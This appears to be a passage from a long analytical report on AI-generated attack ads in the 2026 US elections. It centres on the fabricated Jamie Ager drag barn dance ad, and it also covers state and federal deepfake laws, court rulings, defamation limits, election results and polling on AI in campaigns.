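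An earlier case suggests that an ad can still convey accusations through a ridiculous scene. Fortune (2024) describes a television ad from a 2022 race in which a rival political action committee used AI to put the face of a candidate named Perkins on an actor playing a high school student. A principal calls him into the office and berates him for failing to keep communities safe and create jobs. The scene was obviously fictional, and a label disclosed the use of "deep learning computer technology".

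Perkins said that the ad was powerful and resonated with voters, that he lacked the money and staff to counter it, and that it was one of many reasons he lost. A defeated candidate isn't the best judge of why he lost, so this is weak evidence of the ad's effect on votes. But his account fits the way the ad was written. It used classroom comedy to make ordinary charges about crime and jobs, just as the yoga ad used a class to make charges about police, prisons and socialism. PolitiFact found a similar combination in Texas, where AI ads by Citizens for Sanity exaggerated positions and amplified unsupported narratives.

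The joke can also draw attention away from the claims. WHQR's columnist suspected that Lee used AI partly because voters have learned to tune out ordinary attack ads and this one was harder to ignore. Much of the argument about the ad was over whether the pictures were cruel, funny or creepy. Checking a single line about a Quaker charity required emailing both candidates, searching finance records and calling the charity's offices. Before presenting the results, the columnist told readers interested only in the deepfake that they could skip ahead.

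## The ad showing Jamie Ager hosting a drag barn dance

In October 2026, Republicans in western North Carolina released an ad in which Jamie Ager, the Democratic candidate in the 11th Congressional District, seems to dance with drag queens in a barn full of adults and children. The National Republican Congressional Committee, the party's campaign arm for House races, paid for the ad, and Ager's opponent, state representative Jennifer Balkcom, approved it. The ad had no label, unlike Michael Lee's earlier AI-edited ad about Jessica Bichler.

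Lee and Bruce Blakeman had defended their AI scenes by saying that nobody would believe them, but the committee insisted that its ad was about something real. There was a little truth in this, since Ager's family farm held a festival in 2019 that was open to children and advertised a local drag group. But nobody has produced evidence that Ager danced with drag queens there, or that any of the performers in the ad attended.

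### How the ad used Ager's own words

The ad opens with Ager shouting a line from one of his own ads, "Do you know what we need more of in Washington, D.C.? Barn dances!" Bitzer (2026) compared the two ads in *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust* and found that the Republican version reused Ager's introduction but added a pride flag behind him. Drag queens then appear in the crowd, and the ad cites an article from Breitbart, a right-wing news site.

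A narrator says that Ager hosted a barn dance with drag queens and children. The ad also says that Ager sounds like an ordinary person on television "but he's dancing with they/them", according to the Newsweek article *Republicans defend AI drag queen attack ad amid backlash* (Edwards, 2026). This echoes a well-known 2024 Trump ad, which said that Kamala Harris was "for they/them", pronouns that many nonbinary people use. The ad treats drag, which is a kind of performance, as a gender identity.

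The opening makes the rest more believable. Ager really is enthusiastic about barn dances, so the AI scene seems to show what he had in mind. Viewers who remembered his original ad would also have recognized the beginning of this one and might not have noticed the flag.

The farm also held barn dances regularly. *Around town*, an events column in the Asheville newspaper Mountain Xpress, mentions a Saturday evening in the farm's "Barn Dance Season" with zydeco, a dance music from Louisiana. There is no sign that drag performers were involved in these dances. The ad combined the barn dance from Ager's campaign with the drag group from a different kind of event.

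### The festival and the Breitbart article

The other event was the six-hour "Fantasy Festival at the Farm", held at Hickory Nut Gap Farm on May 4, 2019. According to the Breitbart article, in a passage that Bitzer quotes, it drew about 1,500 responses on Facebook, which is not an attendance count. Organizers encouraged visitors to "put on your fairy wings or Vader helmet". There were games for all ages and two costume contests, one for children 12 and younger and one for everyone else.

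Edwards gives the most exact account of the festival's public listing. The listing advertised costumed entertainers, puppeteers, fire dancers and the Beer City Sisters, an Asheville drag and advocacy group. It did not specifically advertise a drag performance or name "Sister Domina Trix" or "Sister Helen Bedd", the two performers Republicans later talked about most. A parent reading it could have expected to meet people in drag at an event where nearly everyone would be in costume.

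A spokesperson for Ager's campaign told the television station WYFF that the group ultimately did not attend. The campaign has an obvious interest in saying this, and Edwards cites no independent confirmation. But the Republicans can't use the listing to prove that the group came, because it shows only what the organizers planned.

Ager's role in the festival is unclear. Bitzer describes him as the farm's owner and Edwards calls the farm his family's business, so voters could reasonably ask him about an event the farm advertised. Neither account indicates that he organized the festival, invited the group or attended.

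Breitbart published its article on October 16, 2026, more than seven years after the festival and 18 days before the election. Its headline described a "kid-friendly" festival "featuring" drag nuns and named Sister Domina Trix and Sister Helen Bedd. Breitbart may have found the names on the festival's Facebook page, which the article links to, or in material about the group. The word "featuring" implies that the two performers appeared, but the public listing doesn't support that.

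The ad followed within about a week and went further. The listing had advertised a group, and the article had described two of its members appearing at a festival, but the ad showed Ager hosting a barn dance and dancing with the performers.

| Detail in the ad | What is known about it |
| --- | --- |
| Ager calls for more barn dances | He said this in his own campaign ad |
| A pride flag hangs behind him | The flag wasn't in his ad |
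| Drag queens and children were at an event on his farm | The 2019 festival welcomed children and advertised a drag group, but his campaign says the group didn't come |
| The event was a barn dance | It was a costume festival |
| Sister Domina Trix and Sister Helen Bedd were there | Breitbart named them, but the public listing did not |
| Nova and Divine Holeburn, two other drag performers, were there | Nova says she has never been to the farm, and Divine Holeburn says she didn't know Ager had a barn |
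| Ager danced with drag queens | No known source |

Coverage hostile to the ad also confused the two events. *Drag queens issue cease and desist to GOP candidate over deepfaked attack ad* (2026), an article in the LGBTQ magazine The Advocate, says the farm hosted "a dance" in 2019 that was advertised as featuring drag queens. This account is closer to the ad's version than to the listing.

### The fact check and the committee's defense

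The News & Observer, a Raleigh newspaper, published a fact check on October 24. Edwards reports that the newspaper asked the committee for evidence that Sister Domina Trix or Sister Helen Bedd had attended the festival, and that the committee provided none. Bitzer quotes the newspaper's finding that the ad had no disclaimer saying AI had generated any of its content.

The committee made the accusation in an ad, so it should have been able to support it. A photograph or a festival program might have been enough. The fact check doesn't prove that the two performers stayed away, but few people could prove that about a farm festival seven years later.

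Five days later, committee spokesperson Reilly Richardson told Newsweek that the committee "stands by the ad". Richardson again accused Ager of hosting events that exposed young children to "inappropriate performances from individuals like Sister Domina Trix and Sister Helen Bedd", and of trying "to push sexualized performers onto kids".

This makes several claims that the listing doesn't support. It describes one festival as "events" and a group's planned presence as "performances". It also calls the performers "sexualized" without describing what they did. The statement's only support for this is their stage names, which are sexual puns, but a stage name is weak evidence of how a performer behaves at a family festival.

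In the statement, Richardson also didn't address the AI scene, say that Ager had danced with anyone, or mention Nova or Divine Holeburn, who had complained that the committee used their likenesses. The committee was defending a claim about the 2019 festival, which would not have justified the pictures even if it were true.

Spectrum News 1, a cable news channel, reported that Richardson answered a question about the missing label by saying the committee was complying with state law, which doesn't require campaigns to disclose that they used AI in an ad. That is a fair description of the law, but it doesn't explain why the committee didn't tell viewers. The answer was also the closest the committee came to acknowledging that it had used AI.

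In Newsweek's coverage, the committee defended the ad and Balkcom did not. The magazine asked her for comment on October 29, and Edwards's article contains no reply. But her campaign had authorized the ad, and The Advocate credits its image of the AI dance to the campaign's YouTube channel.

### Ager's reply

Ager responded in an Instagram video, calling the ad "100 percent fake AI generated lies" and saying it was what candidates resorted to when they had nothing to run on. He also said he was frustrated with the state of the political system and that his campaign was about the "deep values" of western North Carolina.

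"100 percent fake" is an exaggeration. Ager did call for more barn dances, and the festival did take place and advertise a drag group. The ad's makers invented the dance. Ager's spokesperson told WYFF that the group had been expected but didn't come. That answer was less quotable but more useful, because it addressed the festival listing, which a curious voter would find online. Someone who had heard only Ager's version and then found the listing might have decided that he was the one lying.

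His wider point about having nothing to run on is common in campaigns, but the timing gives it some support. The Cook Political Report, which rates the competitiveness of elections, had moved the race to "Lean Democratic". Bitzer notes that as of October 27, registered Republicans had cast only a quarter of the early ballots in the district, although they made up nearly a third of its registered voters. These figures are a rough guide at best, because many North Carolina voters belong to neither party. Bitzer suggested that the ad could be the late surprise the party needed.

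Bitzer calls the ad "guilt by association" on a wedge issue, one that divides the other party's potential voters. He also relates the ad to public worries about AI in a Catawba-YouGov survey. The ad's subject was not unusual. Bitzer cites a Wesleyan Media Project finding that anti-transgender attacks made up 18 percent of all ads for Senate Republicans. *Why Republicans are focusing on transgender issues in competitive 2026 campaigns* (McCullough, 2026) describes one such ad from Kansas. It shows Adam Hamilton, a Methodist pastor and Democratic Senate candidate, in front of footage of dancing drag queens and says that he "preaches the gospel of woke".

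McCullough calls the Kansas ad misleading, but attack ads often place a candidate in front of footage, and viewers can usually tell that an editor has combined the two. The North Carolina ad instead shows Ager and the performers dancing together in the same room.

### The performers' demand

The ad also used the likenesses of people who weren't candidates. Nova, an Asheville drag performer, told WYFF that she had never met Ager, been to his property or performed there. Divine Holeburn said that she had no affiliation with him and that "this barn dance event was not real".

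It isn't clear why the ad's makers chose these two. Nobody seems to have claimed that either was at the 2019 festival, and the committee's statement to Newsweek named only the two Sisters. The makers may have wanted recognizable local drag queens and used whatever photographs they could find.

Nova joked on Instagram that she had been "living my best life being on the news for a second", but called it "a scary situation". She asked what else people would do to "demonize our community" if they could use AI to fake an event like this. Her complaint resembles Bichler's about the yoga ad, but the accusation is more serious. The ad put Nova in a scene that the committee then defended by talking about sexualized performers and children, and that could hurt her long after the election.

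Nova, Divine Holeburn and other performers shown in the ad sent cease-and-desist letters to Balkcom's campaign and the committee. According to The Advocate, the letters gave the recipients until November 2, the day before the election, to pull the ad or face legal action. The deadline put little pressure on the Republicans, since they could run the ad for almost the whole campaign and still comply. On October 29 the committee was standing by the ad.

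Mike Tadych, a First Amendment lawyer, told the Asheville television station WLOS that Nova might be able to sue for misappropriation, the unauthorized use of a person's likeness. He cautioned that the First Amendment gives political ads substantial protection. A misappropriation claim would concern the use of Nova's face, so it would avoid the argument over whether the ad's story about 2019 is true.

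### Footage, re-enactment or fiction

A viewer could take the barn scene as footage of a real dance, a re-enactment of one, or fiction. The ad encourages the first two readings, since the narrator says the dance took place and a news article appears as the source. With either reading, the viewer comes away believing that Ager danced with drag queens in front of children.

This is why spotting the AI would have helped viewers less here than with most of the other ads. A viewer who notices that Bichler's leg is wrapped around her arm knows that the event never happened, but one who notices an odd-looking hand in the barn might conclude only that the committee had no video of the dance and had to illustrate it. News programs and documentaries often use re-enactments, which can be accurate even when made with actors or computer graphics.

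Looking up the claim could make a voter more likely to believe it. A voter who searched for Ager's farm and drag queens would have found the Breitbart article and perhaps the festival listing, both of which seem to confirm the ad. The voter would have had to compare the listing with the ad detail by detail to find out what was wrong.

Other ads in 2026 also started from something true. The salon pictures of Ossoff were based on real payments to a makeup artist. In Texas, the group Citizens for Sanity showed James Talarico rolling out a mat that read "Everybody is welcome" at a border fence, while tattooed men with guns cheered. PolitiFact traced this to his remark that the border should have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". The ad distorted his position by leaving out the lock, but few viewers would think he had actually taken a mat to the border. The Ager ad, however,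 used AI to illustrate an alleged event, so its invented details look like evidence that the event happened.

For the same reason, it would have been hard to defend the ad as a caricature. The scene could really happen, and a farm that holds barn dances is a likely place for it. Sheppard wrote that people had feared convincing fakes, and this scene is closer to one than the yoga ad is.

A label like Lee's would have told viewers that the pictures were artificial, but they could still have taken them for a re-enactment of a real event. To correct that impression, the committee would have had to say that the dance never took place, and then the ad would have had little point.

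## What the law allowed in Georgia, North Carolina and on television

The committee behind the Ager ad was right that North Carolina didn't require a label. On election day, neither North Carolina nor Georgia had a law on AI in campaign ads, though legislators in both states had tried to pass one. A month before the election, Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that North Carolina had no such ban and that Congress had set no federal standard. In October, Rhone (2026) complained in *Nonsexual deepfake images should have real consequences under Georgia law* that Georgia had yet to pass an adequate law.

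### Georgia's three failed bills

In February 2024 the Georgia House voted 148-22 to make election interference with a deepfake a crime. LegiScan's *GA HB986* shows that the state Senate tabled the bill a month later. The American Civil Liberties Union of Georgia had argued that it could criminalize protected speech. Brad Thomas, the Republican who wrote it, replied that impersonating candidates to deceive voters is fraud, according to WABE's *A proposed Georgia deepfake election interference law could return*.

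The next year, the Georgia House turned SB 9, a Senate bill against AI-generated child pornography, into a bill about political deepfakes. The House passed it 152-12 on March 27, 2025, as Tong (2025) reported in *Georgia House advances bill targeting deceptive AI in political campaigns*. The new version needed the Senate's approval, but the Senate formally disagreed with the House's changes on January 28, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

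The House tried a third time, adding nearly the same provisions to SB 594, a Senate bill about online impersonation. BillTrack50's *GA SB594* records that the House passed the bill on March 25, 2026, and that it died on April 2, the last day of the session. Legislators met again in June, but Georgia First Amendment Foundation's *Legislative Watch 2026* (2026) reports that they passed only one major bill, on voting equipment. It isn't clear why the Senate never accepted the deepfake provisions.

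### How the Georgia bills would have treated the Ossoff ads

The Georgia General Assembly's *SB 594* would have created both a crime and a labeling rule. The crime was knowingly publishing "materially deceptive media" within 90 days of an election, with intent to deceive voters and significantly influence a candidate's chances. The media had to show speech or conduct that never occurred and look authentic to "a reasonable observer". The crime applied to staff and paid associates of parties, campaigns and political committees, and exempted satire and parody. A first offense would have been a misdemeanor, and later ones would have been felonies punishable by two to five years in prison.

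Mike Collins's campaign video of Ossoff sneering at farmers fits most of this description, but it came out 358 days before the general election. Jasmine Clark, a Democrat who voted against SB 9, had predicted this problem. In Georgia Recorder's *Georgia House passes bill to criminalize using AI-generated political ads* (2025), she says a well-funded campaign could spend the rest of the year making deceptive material, and asks how anyone would undo the damage.

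The Senate Leadership Fund released its forklift ad 60 days before the election, well inside the window. The salon pictures probably met the bill's definition, but a conviction seems unlikely. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the fund meant to deceive voters, and the fund could have pointed to the ad's joking tone and claimed the satire exemption.

The labeling rule would have mattered more, because it had no 90-day limit and no explicit exemption for satire. SB 594 came too late for the Collins video, but SB 9 had a similar rule and would have taken effect as soon as the governor signed it. The copy in AGORA's *Georgia SB 9 (Ensuring Accountability for Illegal AI Activities Act)* required the label to name the sponsor and the person impersonated, disclose the use of AI, and warn that the events might not have happened. The label's text had to take up at least 30 percent of the picture's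 height and stay on screen for 30 percent of the video. Collins's label would have been too small, and the minimum fine was $10,000.

Both bills, though, allowed AI content in labeled ads "notwithstanding" the new crime, so the campaign could have published the same fabricated speech at any time with a large enough label.

SB 594 shortened the label to a statement that AI was used and reduced its height to 25 percent of the picture's. In a 30-second ad, the label would have had to stay up for nine seconds. Federal rules require the written "paid for by" notice in a television ad to be 4 percent of the picture's height and to last four seconds. The fund might well have dropped the salon pictures rather than cover so much of the screen.

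Sponsors could also have argued that federal law, not Georgia's, governs disclosures in a US Senate race. Stefani Langehennig, an AI policy scholar, explains in Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) that Louisiana's new labeling law avoids that dispute by excluding federal candidates. A Georgia law with the same exception would not have protected Ossoff.

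### The North Carolina bills and the yoga ad

North Carolina came close to a labeling law in June 2024, when each chamber passed its own proposal on AI in political ads. Neither passed the other's, according to Axios' *NC looks to regulate AI use in political ads* (2024). The Senate's version was almost certainly Senate Bill 88, which Michael Lee co-sponsored. WHQR's *Slopping Towards Bethlehem* says the bill would have required disclosure in any campaign ad with AI-generated content but died in the House.

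That doesn't mean the House opposed labels, since the bill also covered other election matters, including challenges to ballots cast by voters who died before election day, according to the legislative staff's summary in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 88*. If WHQR's description is right, Lee's yoga ad would have needed a label. It had one, but whether his joking label was good enough would have depended on the bill's exact wording on size and placement.

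WHQR also describes a House bill that would make some deepfakes a misdemeanor and says legislators filed it in 2026. But its wording, penalty and committee match those of House Bill 934, which legislators filed on April 10, 2025, according to UNC School of Government's *AI Regulatory Reform Act* (2025). The main sponsors of House Bill 934 were two Republicans and two Democrats. PRIA's *NC HB934 2025* lists Eric Ager, Jamie Ager's brother, among the cosponsors and shows no action after the bill went to the House election law committee on May 6, 2025.

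WHQR thought the bill would probably cover Lee's ad, but that is doubtful under the later version, in North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Regulatory Reform Act* (2025). It defines a deepfake as something made "with the intent to deceive" that falsely shows a person speaking or acting, so that "a reasonable person would not know that the depiction is false". It also excludes satire and parody. A House committee added the reasonable-person test and the exclusion to the original version, as UNC School of Government's *Bill Summaries* (2025) explains.

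The contorted pose wouldn't meet that definition. The opening yoga class might, but Lee's label makes intent to deceive hard to prove, and a court would very likely treat the whole scene as satire. The bill wouldn't cover the narrator's claims about socialists and the Quaker group, because it applies to false depictions of people, not false statements about them.

The barn dance ad about Jamie Ager is a closer match because it shows a realistic scene and has no label. But the exclusion also covers works of "artistic or newsworthy value, including commentary, criticism", and nearly every attack ad is criticism. If a court read those words broadly, the bill would hardly ever apply to campaign ads. Under a narrow reading, Ager and the drag performer Nova could each have sued for at least $10,000, because the bill protects anyone falsely depicted, not only candidates. According to *House Bill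 934* (McCraw, 2025), an analysis by the legislature's staff, North Carolina's existing laws on AI images mainly concern sexual material.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Omnibus Artificial Intelligence Protections* (2026), a bill from May, would ban AI in every form of political advertising, including "writings". It would have made Lee's ad illegal even with its label, and would also cover an honest fundraising email drafted with a chatbot. A convicted sponsor would have to pay ten times the cost of making and distributing the ad, and a candidate's committee would also be barred from raising money for two years. By October the state still had no such ban.

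### Labels in most states, bans in three

Georgia and North Carolina were in the minority. Langehennig cites a June 2026 report by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which counted 31 states with election deepfake laws, 28 of which required labels. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with a label. Press reports that put the number of labeling states at 30 probably used a slightly different definition or date.

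California and Texas passed their first laws in 2019, but most states acted in 2024 or later. Not all of the 31 laws were in effect during the campaign. Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* puts the number in effect at around 29.

The bans are narrow. Texas's applies only in the last 30 days before an election, so it would have covered the barn dance ad but not the first forklift ad. In a September case, Walker reports, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint over an ad by the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. She argued that the 30 days should count back from the start of early voting. The ad showed an AI-generated Goodwin at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Patrick's campaign called the video "obvious parody", though it later removed the ads.

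Maryland's ban applies all year, but prosecutors have to prove more. They must show that someone knowingly or recklessly used a deepfake to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing a vote. The law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, but doesn't define harm. Langehennig points out that misleading voters about a candidate doesn't automatically break the law, so even Maryland's ban might not have covered an ad like the one about Ager.

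### Which ads a television station could refuse

Federal law treats candidates' ads very differently from those of outside groups. Under section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, a broadcaster that sells time to a candidate can't censor the ad, even to cut an AI scene, or reject it because it is false. Another provision requires commercial stations to give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime, so a station couldn't have refused to sell Collins any time. Stations have more freedom to turn down candidates in state races like Lee's, but once they sell a candidate time, they can't censor the ad.

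In *Farmers Educational and Cooperative Union v. WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a station isn't liable for defamation in a candidate's broadcast, because it has no power to remove the statement. The person defamed can still sue the candidate.

A station can turn down a super PAC's ad, so it can be liable if it runs a defamatory one. This is why lawyers write to stations as well as sponsors. A letter explaining that an ad is false makes it harder for the station to say later that it didn't know.

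Senator Marsha Blackburn had some leverage in Tennessee because an outside group had bought the ad that Comcast and Viamedia reportedly took off the air. Ossoff's demand also concerned an outside group's ad, but a station took little legal risk by airing an ad that showed him at a salon. When Lee's lawyers wrote to stations about Marcia Morgan's ads in 2022, the stations may have been unable to help him, because federal law barred them from censoring the ads if her campaign had bought the time.

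The Ager ad is harder to classify because a party committee paid for it but the candidate, Jennifer Balkcom, approved it. A station that wanted to drop it would have needed legal advice on whether it counted as Balkcom's own broadcast.

These rules don't cover social media platforms, which can remove a candidate's video under their own policies. The rules therefore didn't apply to most of Bruce Blakeman's videos.

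### The two federal commissions

Neither federal agency involved required AI labels. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters, proposed in July 2024 requiring stations to announce when a political ad contained AI-generated content, but it had not adopted the rule by the 2026 election. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a June alert from the law firm Wiley, says that federal law did not yet regulate such ads.

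The Federal Election Commission enforces campaign finance law, which bans candidates from fraudulently claiming to speak for an opponent in a way that damages that opponent. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had asked the commission to write a rule applying this ban to deepfakes. In September 2024 the commission declined, but said the ban already applied whatever technology a candidate used.

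The Collins video is the ad most likely to have violated that ban, since a fake Ossoff speaks in the first person and insults his own voters. The campaign could have argued that its label, though hard to find, showed there was no fraud. The commission could not decide the matter because it had lost its quorum in the spring of 2025 and still lacked one when the video came out. The ban did not cover the makeup ads because it applies to candidates and people working for them, but not to an independent super PAC.

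### The free-speech objection

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression opposes both bans and compulsory labels. Its lawyer John Coleman told WHQR that the First Amendment protects political speech even when it is "false, exaggerated, offensive, or even in poor taste". He thought many of the bills were too broad because they covered parody, memes and ordinary commentary, and often applied to anyone who shared a video.

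That objection is strong against North Carolina's proposed ban on all AI in political ads, but much weaker against Georgia's SB 594. The Georgia bill covered only people working for campaigns and political groups, and it exempted satire, so a grandmother could have shared the Collins video without committing a crime.

Coleman objects that labels compel speech, because the government forces a speaker to add a message. Supporters reply that campaigns already have to do this. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls AI disclosure "a familiar concept" because federal and state rules already require disclosures on certain political ads. The Supreme Court upheld such requirements 8-1 in *Citizens United* (2010), where it also struck down limits on corporations' independent political spending.

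The comparison is imperfect because "Paid for by" identifies the speaker, while an AI label describes the message and might make viewers distrust an accurate ad. But when an ad shows an event that never happened, the label gives viewers a fact that the sponsor already knows. Lee and Bichler both supported disclosure, though they agreed on little else about the yoga ad. Lee told WHQR that the state should "regulate the deception, not the tool".

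Coleman would rather answer false speech with more speech. Public Citizen's *Tracker* gives the usual reply, that a deepfake could come out days or hours before an election, with no time to debunk it. The Ager ad partly supports both arguments. The News & Observer published its fact check ten days before the election, but early voting had already begun.

### What the courts have decided

The best-known ruling on these laws is *Kohls v. Bonta*, from California. In 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign ad with an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice. He sued over AB 2839, a new state law that restricted deceptive AI content about candidates in the months around an election and let people sue those who distributed it. The law allowed satire only if it was labeled.

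In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law. He accepted that the state had an interest in protecting elections but found the law far too broad, since California could respond to false political speech in less restrictive ways. He also objected to the label required on satire, which had to be as large as the biggest text in the video and would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. Mendez temporarily left in place the requirement for a spoken label on audio-only content.

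In August 2025, he issued final rulings striking down AB 2839 and a companion law, AB 2655, which had required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. He found that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with the federal law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post.

After a California ruling, the R Street Institute wrote that the bans in Texas and Minnesota stood "on shaky legal ground". But Kohls had less success challenging Minnesota's law with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block the law, finding that it didn't cover Kohls's labeled parodies and that Franson had waited too long to sue. The judge didn't decide whether the ban was constitutional.

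The California rulings don't bind courts in Georgia or North Carolina, but they suggest which of the failed bills would have been vulnerable. North Carolina's complete ban would be very hard to defend because it covers truthful ads too. The crime in Georgia's SB 594 had a better chance of surviving a challenge because it required an intent to deceive. The bill's label requirement might have been weaker, even though courts are more willing to accept labels than bans, because text a quarter of the screen's height would raise much the same problem as California's label for satire. New York's rule, with smaller text and an exemption for satire, looks safer.

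### Why defamation suits come too late

Coleman pointed out that defamation law already covers some harmful uses of AI, which can include a fabricated video that conveys a false statement of fact. But under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, all public officials and candidates who sue for defamation must prove a knowing or reckless falsehood, as Bichler would have had to do.

The evidence for this is usually in the sponsor's emails and drafts, which the plaintiff normally gets only after months of litigation. In Georgia, a defendant can add to the delay by asking the court to dismiss a suit over speech on a public issue, which generally pauses the exchange of evidence. Judges are also very reluctant to order someone to stop speaking before a trial. A candidate who wins the suit is therefore likely to get money after the election rather than a correction before it. The barn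 dance ad came out less than three weeks before Ager's election day.

Rhone describes further obstacles in the case of Bianca Motley Broom, mayor of College Park, Georgia. An anonymous social media account posted an apparently AI-generated picture of her kissing a man who wasn't her husband. To sue for defamation, she would have to find out who made it and prove their intent. Campaign ads are easier to trace because their sponsors usually identify themselves, but intent is just as hard to prove.

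Satire is even better protected. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the preacher Jerry Falwell had sued over a crude parody that nobody could reasonably take as fact. The Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that a public figure can't recover damages for emotional distress over such a parody without proving a knowing or reckless false statement of fact. Bichler's complaint about the contorted pose was also about dignity, so she would have faced the same barrier.

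Sponsors can easily ignore cease-and-desist letters because they know a lawsuit would be slow. In Wisconsin, lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for the US House, demanded that Representative Derrick Van Orden stop posting AI videos that falsely attributed words to her. Walker reports that Van Orden replied with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist".

Coleman's position does not solve this problem. He accepts defamation law as a remedy, but speaking to WHQR, he warned against laws that let candidates get content blocked and fight over it in court during a race. Without a fast procedure, even a successful suit does little for voters. Lee had already won the election by the time his suit against Morgan produced her statement of regret.

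## What is known about the effect on voters

Jon Ossoff, Kathy Hochul, Jessica Bichler and Jamie Ager all won on November 3, 2026. The AI-edited ads evidently didn't prevent their wins, but may have lost them some votes, made no difference, or even helped them. Polls show that most Americans are worried about AI in campaigns, but that worry may not lead them to vote against the people who use it. Experiments are better evidence, but most tested realistic fakes or plain text rather than caricatures, and none appears to have tested the ads in these four races.

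### The results

| Race | Democrat | Republican | Democratic margin | Previous result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Senate, Georgia (87% counted) | Ossoff, 58.8% | Collins, 41.2% | 17.5 points | Ossoff won by 1.2 points in January 2021 |
| Governor, New York | Hochul | Blakeman | about 20 points | Hochul won by about 6 points in 2022 |
| State Senate District 7, North Carolina | Bichler, 52.6% | Lee, 47.4% | 5.2 points | Lee won in 2024 |
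| US House District 11, North Carolina | Ager, 57.1% | Balkcom, 41.3% | 15.8 points | A Republican, Chuck Edwards, won by about 14 points in 2024 |

The North Carolina figures are the official results from the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *General Election Results by Contest* (2026). The Georgia figures come from AJC's *Georgia U.S. Senate Election Results 2026 Live Vote Counts* (2026), so the final margin may differ. Ossoff's lead of about 673,000 votes was larger than the estimated number of votes still to count, so the winner was no longer in doubt. *It's official* (Tagami, 2026) reports that Georgia has since certified its results.

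Hochul beat Blakeman by 1.2 million votes, improved her share in all 62 counties and carried his home county, Nassau, according to Campbell (2026) in *Gov. Hochul won with a mandate from voters*. Hughes (2026), in *Hochul beating Blakeman in Nassau, Suffolk*, reports that Blakeman received nearly 87,000 fewer votes on Long Island than Lee Zeldin, the Republican candidate four years earlier.

Bichler's race was the closest of the four. *Michael Lee's Two-Front War* (Billman, 2026) describes Lee's seat as a swing district that Democrats repeatedly target. He might have led the state Senate if he had kept it. In a WWAY report the day after he lost, *Jessica Bichler discusses Senate District 7 victory, controversial AI ad and priorities for office* (Smelser, 2026), Bichler talked about the yoga ad, her win and her plans for office.

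### Why the results can't measure one ad

Democrats did well almost everywhere that day. In North Carolina, Roy Cooper won the US Senate race by 19.7 points, two years after Trump had carried the state by about 3 points. Democrats finished ahead in 11 of the state's 14 US House districts, up from four in 2024. Ager would probably have done well whatever the Republicans had put in their ad. Bichler was also helped by a strong local Democratic vote. Schachtman (2026), in *Election 2026*, reports that Democrats swept the school board and county commission races in New Hanover County.

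Christina Greer, a political scientist at Fordham University, likewise told Campbell that it was hard to tell whether New Yorkers had voted for Hochul or against Trump. Hochul also offered voters things unrelated to AI. Her campaign advertised free school meals, and millions of energy rebate payments of up to $200 reached voters shortly before the election.

The candidates also started from different positions. Ossoff, Hochul and Lee were incumbents, and Lee lost. Ossoff had raised a very large amount of money. No incumbent ran in Ager's race. With four races and this many differences between them, it isn't possible to work out what the ads contributed.

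The available evidence lacks a comparison group of similar voters who didn't see the ad. Comparing races that had AI-edited ads with races that didn't wouldn't solve this, because sponsors choose where to run them. If candidates who are behind are more willing to take risks, as Peter Loge suggested to Newsday, AI-edited ads will often appear in losing campaigns even if they win some votes.

Early voting in North Carolina began before the barn dance ad came out, but comparing early and election-day results doesn't establish whether the ad hurt Ager. He won 62.5 percent of the early in-person vote and 42.5 percent of the election-day vote. Cooper's share also fell, from 63.6 percent to 47.8 percent statewide, because Republicans were more likely to vote on election day. Ager's drop was about four points larger than Cooper's. The ad may have caused that difference, but it could also mean that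 Democrats in Ager's district were especially likely to vote early. Many early voters probably saw the ad before they voted, which further weakens the comparison.

Any effect was probably small. In 59 experiments published in 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed presidential campaign ads to about 34,000 people. On average, an ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, and the effect on vote choice was too small to distinguish from zero. Those ads were conventional, so an AI-edited ad might have a larger or smaller effect. But for Lee to win, about 2,400 of the district's 92,000 voters, or 2.6 percent, would have had to switch from Bichler to him, and even an unusually effective ad could fall short of that.

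This is also a reason for caution about the headline of an NPR article, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). In September, another NPR article, *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026), said it was unclear whether the ads would turn out voters, and the election results don't settle that. They do show that a candidate can win despite many of these ads. James Talarico, whom Javaid describes as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI, so the strategists don't seem to have taken the losses as a reason to stop.

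### Disapproval in the polls

The Catawba-YouGov survey, a national poll from September 2026, asked about AI in campaigns in general rather than about any of these ads. Bitzer gives the main results:

| Response | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Very or somewhat concerned about the use of AI in the midterms | 68% |
| Concerned about misleading AI political content that looks real | 78% |
| Would worry that a realistic video of a candidate making a controversial statement could be fake | 74% |
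| Expect AI's overall effect on democracy to be negative | 53% |
| Favor requiring labels on AI-generated political content | 85% |
| Favor making it illegal to distribute AI content that falsely depicts a candidate or election official | 85% |

In the last two results, 85 percent favor labels and 85 percent favor a ban, so at least 70 percent must favor both. Many people who want labels therefore don't think labels are enough. But the question about a ban, as Bitzer words it, covers any content that shows candidates "saying or doing something they did not say or do". Taken literally, that includes Bichler with her leg around her arm. Someone who said yes may have been thinking of something more like the Collins video, and we can't tell from that answer whether they would also ban satire.

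The 74 percent figure suggests another problem, that people may also doubt real videos. This could help a politician dismiss a real recording of a damaging remark as fake.

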